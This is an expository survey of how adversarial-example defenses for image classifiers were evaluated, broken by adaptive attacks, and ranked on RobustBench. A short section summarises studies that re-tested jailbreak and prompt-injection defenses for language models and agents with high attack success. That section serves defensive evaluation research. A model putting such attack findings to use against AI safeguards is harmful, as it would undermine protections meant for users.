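In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues estimated that the share of defenses tested with adaptive attacks had risen from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Every defense they studied had source code available, either publicly or on request, while four of the nine in the ICLR study had complete public code.

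The team chose thirteen defenses from recent papers at three leading conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, and still got around all of them. They picked papers that illustrated different ideas, so the result isn't an estimate of the failure rate across the field. But they reported every defense they had selected, and the designers of twelve confirmed the results. The table shows some of the drops on CIFAR-10. The budgets differ between rows, so each defense's score should be compared only with its own earlier score.

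| Defense | Reported accuracy | Accuracy after re-test | Flaw in the original test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several networks vote, using an error-correcting code | 57% | 5% | Parts of the defense weakened the gradient |
| Each layer keeps only its strongest signals | 50% | 0.16% | Sudden jumps in the output hid the gradient |
| Several networks trained to differ from each other | 48% | 0% | The attack took too few steps, and they were too small |
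| A separate detector checks each class | 30% | 11% | The attack tried to fool every detector at once |
| The model averages its answers over blends with other images | 57% | 43.9% | The attack didn't account for the blending |

The third row is an example of ordinary testing mistakes. The designers had run several similar, well-known attacks for ten steps, with each step a tenth of the budget. Such an attack reaches the edge of the budget only if every step goes in the same direction. When Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size of one of these attacks, accuracy fell from 48% to 26%. It fell to 10% with 250 steps, and to 7% with three attempts per image. A different attack, published after the defense, fooled the network on the remaining images.

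In the last row, most of the reported accuracy was real but came from adversarial training, which the defended network had also gone through. Without the blending, the network scored 42.5%, so the blending had added about one percentage point instead of nearly fifteen.

One of the thirteen papers reported nearly 40% accuracy at an L∞ budget of 0.5 per pixel, which lets an attacker turn every picture the same grey. Its reviewers should have seen from this result that the attack had failed. Three of the thirteen papers had no adaptive attack, and most of the others had a weak one. Some designers reused an attack that had broken an earlier defense without adjusting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than those in the original papers.

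They concluded that no fixed attack can show whether a defense works, because for any attack somebody can build a weak defense that stops it. They completely broke two defenses that AutoAttack, an automated set of attacks, broke only partly. This is a serious problem for a headline metric, because scores are easiest to compare when everyone runs the same test, but a good test of a new defense has to be designed for that defense.

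### Why reviewers accepted broken defenses

In *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, a blog post about the thirteen re-tests, Carlini (2020) complained that defenses were still failing "in just the same way as before". He was most worried that the papers had argued at length that their defenses didn't hide gradients, when they did. He gave three reasons why such papers got accepted. Good evaluations are difficult, especially for people without a background in security. There were too few expert reviewers for the fifty to a hundred defenses submitted to each big conference, so a few bad ones would get through by luck. And researchers who have spent six months on a defense have little reason to try hard to break it, because breaking it would leave them nothing to publish.

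Carlini also blames the preference for large claims. As far as he could tell, a defense paper got accepted only if it claimed to work under every threat model, preferably with very high accuracy. Good papers with narrower claims got rejected, while "basically any paper that claims strong results on all threat models" was wrong. This preference would favour weak tests even if everyone were honest. If two teams have equally good defenses, but one tests hard and reports 45% while the other tests badly and reports 80%, reviewers who like high numbers will pick the second paper.

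This is one reviewer's impression, without data on rejected papers, and the defense on the ICLR 2018 list that claimed 16% is a counterexample. The field also rewarded people who exposed the problem. The paper by Athalye and colleagues won a best paper award at ICML, according to a blog post of the same name, *Obfuscated gradients give a false sense of security* (2018). Researchers could build careers on re-testing other people's defenses, but they got no such reward for testing their own equally hard.

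### The same failure with language models

A good defense for a language model has a low attack success rate, so testing it with a weak attack makes the rate too low and the defense look stronger than it is. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini, et al., 2025) re-tested 12 recent defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Its attacks had success rates above 90% against most of them, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero.

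Some researchers consider the state of adaptive testing worse than it was for image classifiers a decade earlier. Many researchers test a new defense on a fixed collection of prompts that worked on older models, which doesn't show whether the defense can stop new attacks. They do this partly because a thorough test takes much more work for language models than for image classifiers. Programs that needed little computing power found image classifiers' mistakes better than any person could. No automatic attack is as reliable against language models, and skilled people still often beat the programs.

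Carlini took part in the 2018, 2020 and 2025 re-tests, and Tramèr in the last two, so the evidence that the pattern recurred comes partly from the same people. But others describe the same practice. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) finds that most evaluations of agents, which are language models that act through software tools, still assume an attacker who never adapts.

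Progent, a defense that controls an agent's actions from outside the language model, may be an exception. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) re-tested it and reported an attack success rate of 4.2% before the attacker adapted and 2.6% afterwards. A defense outside the model may well be harder to bypass with injected text. However, an attacker who adapts should do at least as well as one who doesn't, so the drop could be a warning sign about the test. It could also be due to chance, since the sample size was three.

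### Testing the attacks themselves

A high score can come from a weak attack, so evaluators need a way to test the attack. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) do this by running it on a network that has known adversarial examples. They take a test image and generate altered copies, some well inside the budget and others right at its edge. They keep the defended network except for its last layer, which they retrain to give the inner copies one label and the edge copies another. The modified network gives the original image the first label, so the edge copies are adversarial examples within the budget. They then run the defense's original attack on this network. If the attack can't find an adversarial example there, its failure on the real defense is weak evidence that the defense works. They also try random guessing to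 check that the adversarial examples aren't too easy to find.

The original evaluations of 11 of 13 published defenses failed this test. Other researchers had already broken nine of those 11 defenses, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two. Failing the test shows that an evaluation couldn't have revealed a weakness, not that the defense is weak. This lets a reviewer reject the evidence without first breaking the defense. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) had offered a more passive check that takes six measurements while a gradient attack runs and automatically flags common technical faults.

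Even a well-known attack can be weak if its code is bad. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) presents AttackBench, which compared 102 attacks on nine networks with the same limit on computation. For each attack, the team plotted accuracy against perturbation budget and measured how close the curve came to the best result from all the attacks combined, with 100% meaning a match. On CIFAR-10, one leading attack scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another. Two teams testing the same model with the same attack could therefore report very different robust accuracies if they used different libraries.

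*Adversarial Frontiers* uses this kind of score to choose combinations of attacks. By this measure, the largest combination matched or beat AutoAttack on 10 to 13 of 13 held-out defenses, depending on the norm. But AutoAttack already scored above 98% on all 13 in L∞, so weak attacks may now be a small source of error in evaluations of established image defenses. A high score could still be misleading for a new defense that defeats every attack in the comparison, because the best known result would also overstate the defense's robustness.

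Work on language models is at an earlier stage. *AdversariaLLM* (2025) reports that published attack code often contains bugs and that papers use different threat models, data and judges, often without saying so. It collects 12 attacks and 13 judges in one toolbox, much as CleverHans did for images nine years earlier.

AI agents might eventually do the re-testing. In March 2025, *AutoAdvExBench* had an agent attack published image defenses. The agent broke 18 of the 24 defenses that people had rewritten as tidy exercises, but only 9 of the 51 in their original research code. Agents have become much better at software work since then, so the second figure is probably out of date. If they can now handle messy research code, a reviewer could have an agent attack a defense before accepting the paper, which would take little expert time.

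## What did the public ranking of robust models reward?

Designing a new attack for every defense is slow, so *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced an automatic test called AutoAttack. It runs four attacks with fixed settings on any image classifier. Croce and Hein had noticed that even papers trying to follow the 2019 checklist from Carlini and colleagues could evaluate defenses badly, and they blamed the lack of a procedure that works without tuning. Later in 2020, AutoAttack became the basis of RobustBench, the public ranking of robust models.

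### Four attacks in a row

PGD, the usual attack, requires the user to choose a step size, and a bad choice makes a model look more robust than it is. AutoAttack's version starts with a step size of twice the perturbation budget and checks its progress at intervals. If fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the highest loss found has stopped rising, it halves the step size and returns to the best point so far.

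The usual loss can also fail. A classifier computes a raw score for each label before it converts them to scores between 0 and 1. When the winning label's score gets very close to 1, the gradient of the loss rounds to zero and PGD has nothing to follow. Croce and Hein therefore added a loss that depends only on the relative sizes of the raw scores $z$:

$$\text{DLR} = -\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}.$$

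Here $z_y$ is the correct label's raw score, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest raw scores. If the correct label scores 10 and the next two labels score 8 and 5, the loss is −2/5, or −0.4. Multiplying all the raw scores by 100 leaves the loss and the model's answer unchanged, but pushes the correct label's final score from about 0.88 to 1, where the gradient of the usual loss vanishes. On one CIFAR-10 defense, the attack left accuracy at 79.67% with the usual loss and 41.16% with the new one.

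AutoAttack runs PGD with each of these losses. Its third attack looks for the smallest change that causes a mistake, and its fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes and keeps the useful ones, without using any gradient. Each attack targets only the images on which the earlier attacks failed. The variety matters because any of the four can fail on a particular model. On one defense, the attack with the usual loss left accuracy at 89%, while another attack reduced it to zero.

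Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components. For all but one, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, by more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight. The corrections also changed the ranking of defenses. One defense had a reported robust accuracy of 66.9% on CIFAR-10, almost 20 points higher than the older network from Mądry and colleagues. Under AutoAttack, that defense scored 26.93% and the older network scored 44.04%. Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defenses, not a definitive one.

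### Which defenses could enter

Croce and colleagues set a single budget for all models in each ranking. Besides the two CIFAR-10 rankings, they opened one for ImageNet at 4/255 in L∞ and one for CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, at 8/255. To enter, researchers need a public paper and must normally submit the trained model so that the organizers can run AutoAttack themselves.

The organizers excluded models whose gradients are mostly zero, models that give random answers, and models that solve an optimization problem each time they classify an image. Gradient attacks do badly against all three, and the organizers knew of no standard test that would measure their robustness reliably. They admitted that the exclusions could bias the ranking and promised to lift them if such a test appeared. In the meantime, they thought reliable scores were more important than admitting every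 kind of defense.

That choice makes sense given what happened to RobustML, an earlier website that collected claims about defenses and relied on outsiders to re-test them. The re-tests didn't come in often enough to keep the site up to date. According to RobustBench's FAQ, a test can mostly do without adaptive attacks if the ranking restricts which models may enter. There are more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples, so readers may learn more from a somewhat imperfect test run on every entry than from a perfect one run on a few.

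The organizers also allowed for attacks stronger than AutoAttack. The ranking has one column for the AutoAttack score and another for the lowest score anyone has obtained, called the best known robust accuracy. The second column determines a model's place. AutoAttack prints a warning if Square Attack lowers the score by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished, a known sign that those attacks got stuck. The warning was added because of a single case, the defense that keeps only each layer's strongest signals. AutoAttack measured its robust accuracy at 18.50%, and restarting Square Attack 30 times lowered that to 7.40%.

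Defenses outside the ranking have also adopted its settings. *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025) describes a method that cleans up an image before classifying it, but still reports results under AutoAttack at the ranking's budgets and compares them with those of the ranking's leaders.

### Thirty points in six years

The table follows the main steps in the CIFAR-10 L∞ ranking, as RobustBench listed it in April 2026. It leaves out some models that led only briefly. The scores for models from before 2020 come from running AutoAttack on them later.

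| Date of paper | Robust accuracy | Gain in points | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.04% | – | Adversarial training with PGD |
| Mid-2019 | 53.08% | 9.0 | A new training loss |
| Late 2019 | 59.53% | 6.5 | Extra images without human labels |
| October 2020 | 65.87% | 6.3 | A larger network and better-tuned training |
| March 2021 | 66.56% | 0.7 | New ways of varying the training images |
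| Mid-2023 | 70.69% | 4.1 | 50 million images from a better generator |
| Late 2023 | 71.07% | 0.4 | A redesigned network |
| Mid-2024 | 73.71% | 2.6 | 300 million generated images and a larger network |

TRADES, the new loss of 2019, balances accuracy on clean images against accuracy on attacked ones. It produced the largest gain in the table from a training idea alone, since the network was the same size as in 2018. Even so, a 2020 paper on overfitting reached 53.42% on a wider network by stopping ordinary adversarial training early.

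Several papers entered more than one model, which helps separate the causes. The October 2020 paper's largest network scored 57.14% when trained only on CIFAR-10 and 65.87% with extra images. A much smaller network trained with the extra images scored 62.76%. It had the same design as the 2019 leader, which had also used extra images and scored 59.53%. So about half of the 6.3-point gain over the 2019 leader came from the larger network, and the other half from changes in training.

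In 2021 researchers began to replace the extra photographs with generated images. A model trained with 100 million generated images and no outside photographs reached 66.10%, very close to the record at the time. Two years later another team reached 70.69% with a network of the same size and half as many generated images, taken from a better generator, so the quality of the images evidently mattered as well as the number.

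The top ten models all depend on at least 20 million generated images. Judging by the notes beside each entry, the best model trained on neither generated images nor outside photographs ranks 38th, with 58.09%. That is only five points above TRADES, after five more years of work on losses, training schedules and network designs.

Croce and colleagues wanted the ranking to "clearly identify the most successful ideas in training robust models". In a way it did, by showing that extra images help far more than most new methods. The organizers also marked which models used outside data, so readers could compare them more fairly. But a researcher who wanted first place had much more reason to scale up the 2017 recipe than to look for a replacement.

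The ranking can't have caused the whole trend, though. About 22 of the 30 points came from papers that were out by October 2020, around the time the ranking opened, and researchers were already using extra data and larger networks. The ranking may have encouraged them to continue.

### A record that did not last

The highest AutoAttack score in the CIFAR-10 L∞ ranking is 75.28%, from MeanSparse, a 2024 method by Amini and colleagues. MeanSparse is added to a network after training and suppresses small variations in its internal signals. Adding it to the 73.71% model seemed to raise the score by about 1.5 percentage points without retraining.

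The gain disappeared under an adaptive attack. When evaluators ran PGD with an approximate gradient for the add-on, a method that had defeated thermometer encoding in 2018, accuracy fell to 73.10%. RobustBench therefore ranks the model second, behind the one it was built on. The other MeanSparse model in the same ranking fell from 72.08% to 68.94%, about two points below its base model. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 44.78% to 42.25% according to RobustBench, again just below the base model.

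Something similar had happened in 2021, when a model with an added block based on differential equations scored 71.28% under AutoAttack. That would have been a record by almost five points. But its accuracy dropped to 64.20% on images that evaluators had altered to fool its base model, which scored 66.56%. AutoAttack had issued a warning for this model but did not for MeanSparse.

These cases are the overadaptation the organizers had worried about, whether or not anyone intended it. Near the top of the ranking, a change that only makes the fixed attacks slightly less effective can be enough for first place. The second column corrected both records, but only because someone chose to attack those models. The higher figure is still in use. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a study of what robust models lose in ordinary accuracy, lists the MeanSparse model as the most robust and gives its score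 as 75.28%.

### How high can the score go?

The 73.71% model comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They wanted to know why robustness on such small pictures was still unsolved after a decade, and whether more computing power would solve it. To find out, they fitted scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data. The basic form is

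$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E,$$

where $N$ is the number of adjustable weights in the network and $D$ the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. $E$ is the loss that would remain if both were infinite. Since nearly all the images were generated, the team also let $B$ and $E$ depend on how closely the generator's images resemble real ones.

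They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on up to 100 million images from generators of differing quality. The formula they fitted also predicted the loss well for two sets of generated images they had left out of the fitting.

The formula showed that the previous leaders had trained networks that were too large on too few images. A network less than a third the size of the 70.69% model reached 71.59% with the same computation. The team then trained a larger network with more computation and got 73.71%, with a clean accuracy of 93.68%.

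The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off at around 90%, even with unlimited images of perfect quality. Getting there would require about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, which the team estimates would take 25,000 high-end chips 3,000 years. Their best model took a little over 10²¹, so the gap is a factor of several hundred million. An extrapolation this long could easily be far off, and a better training method would change the formula, but the forecast does suggest that scaling up the current method won't close the gap.

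### When the label is wrong

A ceiling below 100% could be a flaw in the formula or a limit of the test. Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 attacked images, out of 10,000, that their best model misclassified. Three team members classified each image and said whether they were confident. GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model, also classified the images.

On average, the three raters classified only about 64% of the difficult images correctly. If they had got all of the other 7,371 images right, their average accuracy on the full set would have been 90.46%. They did much better on the same images before the attack, so low resolution doesn't explain most of the errors.

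The team counted an attacked image as valid if one person labelled it correctly with high confidence, or if at least two of the four raters, including GPT-4, got it right. They found 727 images invalid because they no longer clearly showed the class on their label. Some had become too vague to recognize. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the network. For example, people no longer saw a horse in one attacked picture of a horse, but the test still counted "horse" as the only right answer.

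This undermines the copied labels that made the pixel test so easy to run. Even within the usual budget, whether people can still recognize a picture depends on what changed as well as how much. An attack on a weak network can succeed with a pattern that means nothing to a person, but an attack on a robust network may have to alter what the picture shows. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which images made to attack robust networks fooled people more easily. The copied labels may therefore become less reliable as models improve.

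A score of 100% is therefore the wrong target. On this set of attacked images, a model that agreed with people would be marked wrong on most of the 727 invalid images and score around 93%. A model that scored much higher would have to give answers that people consider wrong. Without the invalid images, the record model's accuracy is 7,371 out of 9,273, or 79.49%, and the estimate for people rises to 96.46%. The model is still well behind people, but the gap is about 17 percentage points, compared with the 26 points between its score on the full set and a perfect score.

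These figures are rough because there were only three human raters, all from the research team. The 90.46% figure also doesn't measure how well people resist attacks, because nobody designed the images to fool people specifically. Ranking models fairly by the corrected score would take extra work, since each model gets its own attacked images and people would have to check a new set for every entry. Removing invalid images can only raise a model's score, because the model got all of them wrong.

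In *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021) had already argued that the budget was unrealistically large. They attacked an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and used a simple detector to look for unusual frequencies in the images and in the network's internal signals. AutoAttack fooled the network on every image, but only 0.33% of its images got past the detector, compared with 40.67% for Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack, which looks for the smallest change that works. They concluded that such a strong test might hold back methods that would be useful in practice.

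Their results support a narrower conclusion. PGD and the fast gradient sign method did no better than AutoAttack against the detector, probably because all three use the full budget. The attackers also didn't try to avoid detection, a weakness in testing that undermined many earlier defenses. But the study does point to a limitation of the ranking. Because models are scored by the label they give, a system that detects an altered image and refuses to answer gets no credit.

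An attack strong enough to test robust models can be too strong to compare ordinary ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a study of what makes image classifiers well-behaved, used weaker attacks because AutoAttack reduced nearly all models without adversarial training to below 10% accuracy.

### What robustness cost in ordinary accuracy

The ranking shows clean accuracy next to robust accuracy, but it doesn't show what an ordinary model would have scored. Bunzel made that comparison in July 2026 for all 186 robust models in four of the rankings. The table shows how many percentage points less accurate the robust models were, on average, on unaltered images. The last column covers only the 90 models that Bunzel could match to a published result for an ordinary model with exactly the same network design.

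| Ranking | Models | Average clean accuracy | Shortfall against the best ordinary model | Shortfall against the same design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 12.0 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 7.7 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 29.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 17.9 | 8.5 |

The last column is a better estimate of how much adversarial training lowers accuracy on unaltered images than a comparison with the best ordinary models, which often have newer designs. The estimate is still inexact because the ordinary results come from different papers and code collections with their own training methods, and only ten of the CIFAR-100 models had an exact match.

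Pursuing robust accuracy didn't lower clean accuracy over time. The ten most robust models in the CIFAR-10 L∞ ranking average 93.65% on clean images, about six points more than the ranking as a whole, probably because extra training images improve both kinds of accuracy. Their average is still 5.85 points below the best ordinary model.

Whether that is a good trade depends on how often attacks happen, and a single ranking can't settle it. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 model gets 99.5% of clean images right and, if it is like other ordinary models, almost none under attack. The top robust model gets 93.68% and 73.71%. If $p$ is the share of images that an attacker has altered, the robust model gives more right answers when

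$$0.9368(1-p)+0.7371\,p > 0.995(1-p),$$

which works out to $p$ above about 7%. For a system that rarely meets an attacker, the ordinary model makes fewer mistakes, though a mistake that an attacker chooses may do far more harm than an accidental one.

The same calculation can reorder the robust models. The sixth-place model combines a robust network with a more accurate one and scores 95.19% on clean images and 69.71% under attack. It classifies more images correctly than the first-place model when fewer than about 27% of them are attacked. A team building a model for everyday use could reasonably prefer it, but the extra clean accuracy does not improve the model's rank.

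### No entries after 2024

Of the 98 models in the CIFAR-10 L∞ ranking, one was published in 2018, 18 in 2019, 25 in 2020, 23 in 2021, 17 in 2022, four in 2023 and ten in 2024. RobustBench listed nothing newer in April 2026, and Bunzel found nothing newer in July. The CIFAR-100 ranking also stops at 2024.

One possible reason is that the competition became less attractive. Recent gains came mostly from scale, and work by Bartoldson and colleagues gave researchers reason to doubt that the last 20 points were worth pursuing. Cost alone is a weaker explanation, because the record model needed roughly a month or two on a single high-end chip, at the chip speed implied by their estimate. Many university groups could afford that, though the experiments leading up to it took much more computing. Researchers may also have moved to language models, which offered more open problems and drew more public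 interest.

The list may also have stopped growing because people stopped updating it. New models appear only if someone submits them and the organizers process the request. In May 2026, the latest news item on Croce and colleagues' page for their software was four years old. The lack of 2025 entries is therefore poor evidence that the field produced nothing new that year.

Papers from 2026 show that the test remained in use after the competition ended. In September, *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still called RobustBench the reference benchmark for adversarial robustness. In November, *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) used nine models from the RobustBench collection to test a new attack that changes only a few pixels. Croce and colleagues had hoped from the start that the collection would be used to test attacks, because attack papers had kept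 testing on the same two defenses. Finding out whether interest in the problem has faded would require counting the new papers that report robust accuracy at 8/255, including those whose models never reached the list.

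## Which image failures did the standard test miss?

RobustBench scores models on image changes that are small in the L∞ or L2 norm. Both norms depend only on how much each pixel changes, not on where the changed pixels are or what they depict. The standard test therefore leaves out many changes that people would hardly notice, and if the size limit is large enough, it includes changes that turn the picture into something else.

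### What a pixel distance gets wrong

In a black picture with a white vertical line one pixel wide and 20 pixels tall, moving the line one pixel to the right turns 20 white pixels black and 20 black pixels white. A person would see the same line, but the L∞ distance is 1, the largest possible, and the L2 distance is √40, or about 6.3. That L∞ distance is over three times the usual MNIST budget of 0.3, and the L2 distance is more than twice the 2.83 that separates the 4 from the 9 in Goodfellow's MNIST example. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that slight rotations have the same effect.

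Small distances can also mislead, because a small change can alter what a picture shows. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) shows a photograph of a goldfinch in which a pineapple has replaced the bird, at an L2 distance of 19. Random noise of the same L2 size is imperceptible when spread over the whole photograph. A model that ignored every change of that size would have to call the pineapple a goldfinch. L∞ has the same problem at larger budgets. The paper cites one experiment in which a change of 16/255 made a cat look like a shower curtain print, and another in which a change of 25/255 reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10 pictures.

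Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, tested whether any Lp norm matches what people notice. They asked 42 people to strengthen a change to a photograph step by step until they could just see it. Two of the changes altered 288 red values in a picture of a cat, either at random points or around the eyes. If each value changes by $a$, the size of both changes is

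$$\|v\|_p = a \cdot 288^{1/p},$$

whatever $p$ is. People who judged by an Lp norm would therefore notice both changes at the same $a$. The median was 62 for the scattered points and 37 for the eyes. The study used only three photographs, but a norm that works for every picture has to work for this one.

Sen and colleagues also looked at why researchers used pixel norms in 27 papers, each with more than 100 citations. About half used norms because other papers had, a fifth assumed without evidence that norms match human perception, and the rest gave no reason. This is fairly direct evidence that researchers kept using norms largely out of convention.

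### When a robust model misses a real change

*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) explains excessive invariance, in which a model keeps its answer even though the right answer has changed. Its extreme example is a model that gives every picture the same label, such as "cat", so no attack can change its answer. Robust accuracy detects this case because the model is wrong about every dog, but it can't detect a model that labels the original pictures correctly and keeps those labels after the pictures are changed to show something else.

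In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018), Jacobsen, Behrmann and their colleagues had already found excessive invariance in ordinary networks. They built a network that can also run backwards. They took the internal values that decide the answer from one photograph and all the other values from a second, then ran the network backwards to make a picture. The picture looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same 1,000 scores as the first photograph.

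Those changes had no size limit. The 2019 paper examined changes within a limit, in models that resist norm-limited attacks. For instance, rounding each MNIST pixel to black or white makes a model robust to changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, but it can also make a 1 and a 4 identical when people could easily tell the original images apart.

Tramèr and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Jacobsen's, measured how often changes within the budget make people see a different digit. For each of 100 test digits, their program searched for a similar digit of another class, rotated or shifted it slightly to line the two up, and made the original as much like it as the budget allowed. One researcher also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people labelled the results, and a change counted as a success if at least 70% of those who saw it agreed on a new label. The program succeeded on 21% of digits at a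 budget of 0.3 and 37% at 0.4, while the handmade changes succeeded on 88% at 0.4.

The robust models mostly kept the original label. On the images that people relabelled after changes of up to 0.3, an ordinary network matched the new human label 33% of the time, and a network trained with PGD at that budget never matched it. Another defense had a proof that it would label at least 87% of test digits correctly under any change up to 0.4. The proof was sound, but it assumed that the original labels still applied. On the handmade images, this defense agreed with people 12% of the time.

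MNIST's tidy pictures help explain how a model can ignore so much and still do well on the ordinary test. The number of bright pixels is generally a poor clue to whether a digit is an 8, but it works fairly well in MNIST. An attacker who can change each pixel's brightness by at most 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1, can't easily change that number, because a white pixel stays brighter than mid-grey. A model that relies on such clues will look both accurate and robust.

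These results come only from MNIST, a simple dataset, with unusually large budgets. Tramèr and colleagues chose it because no other vision task had models robust to changes that large, and they expected the problem to appear elsewhere as training improved. The 2024 human study of attacked CIFAR-10 images did find that changes within 8/255 can alter what people see.

### How far robustness carries over

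*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) compared networks of the same design, trained in different ways on CIFAR-10, under four attacks. Two were norm attacks, one moved pixels slightly to warp the image, and one shifted its colours. The last column gives the share of images that a model classified correctly under all four attacks.

| Trained on | Clean | L∞, 8/255 | L2, 1.0 | Warping | Recolouring | All four |
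|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 94.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| L∞ attacks | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% | 54.5% | 1.0% |
| L2 attacks | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% | 53.5% | 4.0% |
| Warping attacks | 86.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 53.9% | 5.1% | 0.0% |
| Perceptual attacks | 71.6% | 28.7% | 33.3% | 64.5% | 67.5% | 27.8% |

L∞ training helped a lot against recolouring, somewhat against L2 attacks and hardly at all against warping. Warping moves edges, which produces large pixel changes, as with the white line. The L2 budget is twice the one RobustBench uses, so the 19.2% comes from a harsher test than the leaderboard's. But unequal budgets don't explain the whole pattern. In a second experiment, on 100 ImageNet classes, the team chose budgets at which people noticed the different attacks about equally often. The L∞-trained model scored 55.7% against L∞ attacks, 3.7%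 against L2 attacks and 4.6% against warping.

Gains that shrink this quickly suggest that training had optimized for the test. They don't show whether researchers intended this, since any team that trained against a single norm would probably see a similar drop.

Some changes exceed both RobustBench budgets. A patch attack can change the pixels in a small area by any amount. A 5 × 5 patch on a CIFAR-10 picture can reach an L∞ size of 1 and an L2 size of √75, about 8.7, compared with budgets of 0.031 and 0.5. Rotations can also exceed the budgets, and Engstrom and colleagues showed in 2017 that rotating and shifting pictures was enough to fool classifiers.

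Adversarial training has mixed effects on how well models handle noise, blur and weather. Yin and colleagues found in 2019 that it helped against fine-grained disturbances such as noise, but made models worse at handling smooth ones such as fog. A model with a better robustness score can therefore perform worse in fog.

### Replacing or dropping the distance

One way to widen the test is to use a better measure of distance between images. The perceptual attacks in the table use LPIPS, which compares a neural network's internal signals for the two images. Laidlaw and colleagues showed people about 2,800 pairs of images and asked whether they looked the same. Across attacks and budgets, the average LPIPS distance had a 0.94 correlation with the share of people who saw a difference. Training against this distance gave the best result under all four attacks combined, though the model had trained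 on none of them. But its clean accuracy was 15 points lower than with L∞ training.

Learned distances can also be fooled. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) used barely visible changes to reverse which of two pictures a measure scored as closer to an original. Tramèr and colleagues also prove that finding a perfect distance is as hard as solving the classification problem itself. Such a distance would always put images of the same class closer together than images of different classes, so one could label any new image by copying the label of its nearest neighbour.

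*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) dropped the distance limit. It set up a contest in which models had to tell birds from bicycles, and attackers could submit any picture that clearly showed one or the other. Models could decline to answer, but a single confident mistake counted as a break. The contest came much closer to the broad definition of an adversarial example than the pixel test did.

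Later papers seem to have adopted the idea more than the contest. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019), for example, altered colours and textures, then tested the results by asking people which of two pictures was real. They picked the altered picture 47.6% of the time for colour changes and 43.3% for texture changes, where 50% would mean they couldn't tell the difference. The contest may have had trouble competing with the pixel test because it needed people to judge the attackers' pictures, while the pixel test reused the original labels. A pass-or-fail result also gives researchers less information than a percentage, since a defense that improves without becoming unbreakable still fails.

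### Scores over many kinds of change

ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019, tests models without an attacker. It applies 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, snow and fog, to ImageNet photographs at five strengths. The score divides a model's errors on each kind by those of AlexNet, an older network, and averages the ratios. Of the broader tests, ImageNet-C is probably the most widely used. Laidlaw and colleagues used it alongside their attacks, and RobustBench has separate rankings for corrupted images. It is also easy to run, since everyone uses the same files and there is no attack to set up incorrectly.

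Laidlaw and colleagues report that perceptual training did better than norm training on a relative version of the score, which counts only the rise in errors over clean images. That version favours models that are less accurate on clean images. A model whose error rate rises from 28% to 38% scores better than one whose rate rises from 5% to 20%, although it makes almost twice as many mistakes.

Also in 2019, Kang and colleagues proposed a score for unforeseen attacks. It divides a model's accuracy under an attack it never trained on by the accuracy of models trained against that attack. Researchers have sometimes reused the attacks without the score. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) tests on eight attacks from the same project, but its main measure is union accuracy, the share of images a model classifies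 correctly under every attack in the set.

Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, set up a public ranking to bring such tests together. It covers 16 defended models and nine kinds of attack, each at 20 strengths. Its main score also compares a model with the best available for each attack:

$$\text{CR}_{\text{avg}} = 100 \times \operatorname*{mean}_{P}\ \frac{\text{acc}(h,P)}{\text{acc}^*(P)}.$$

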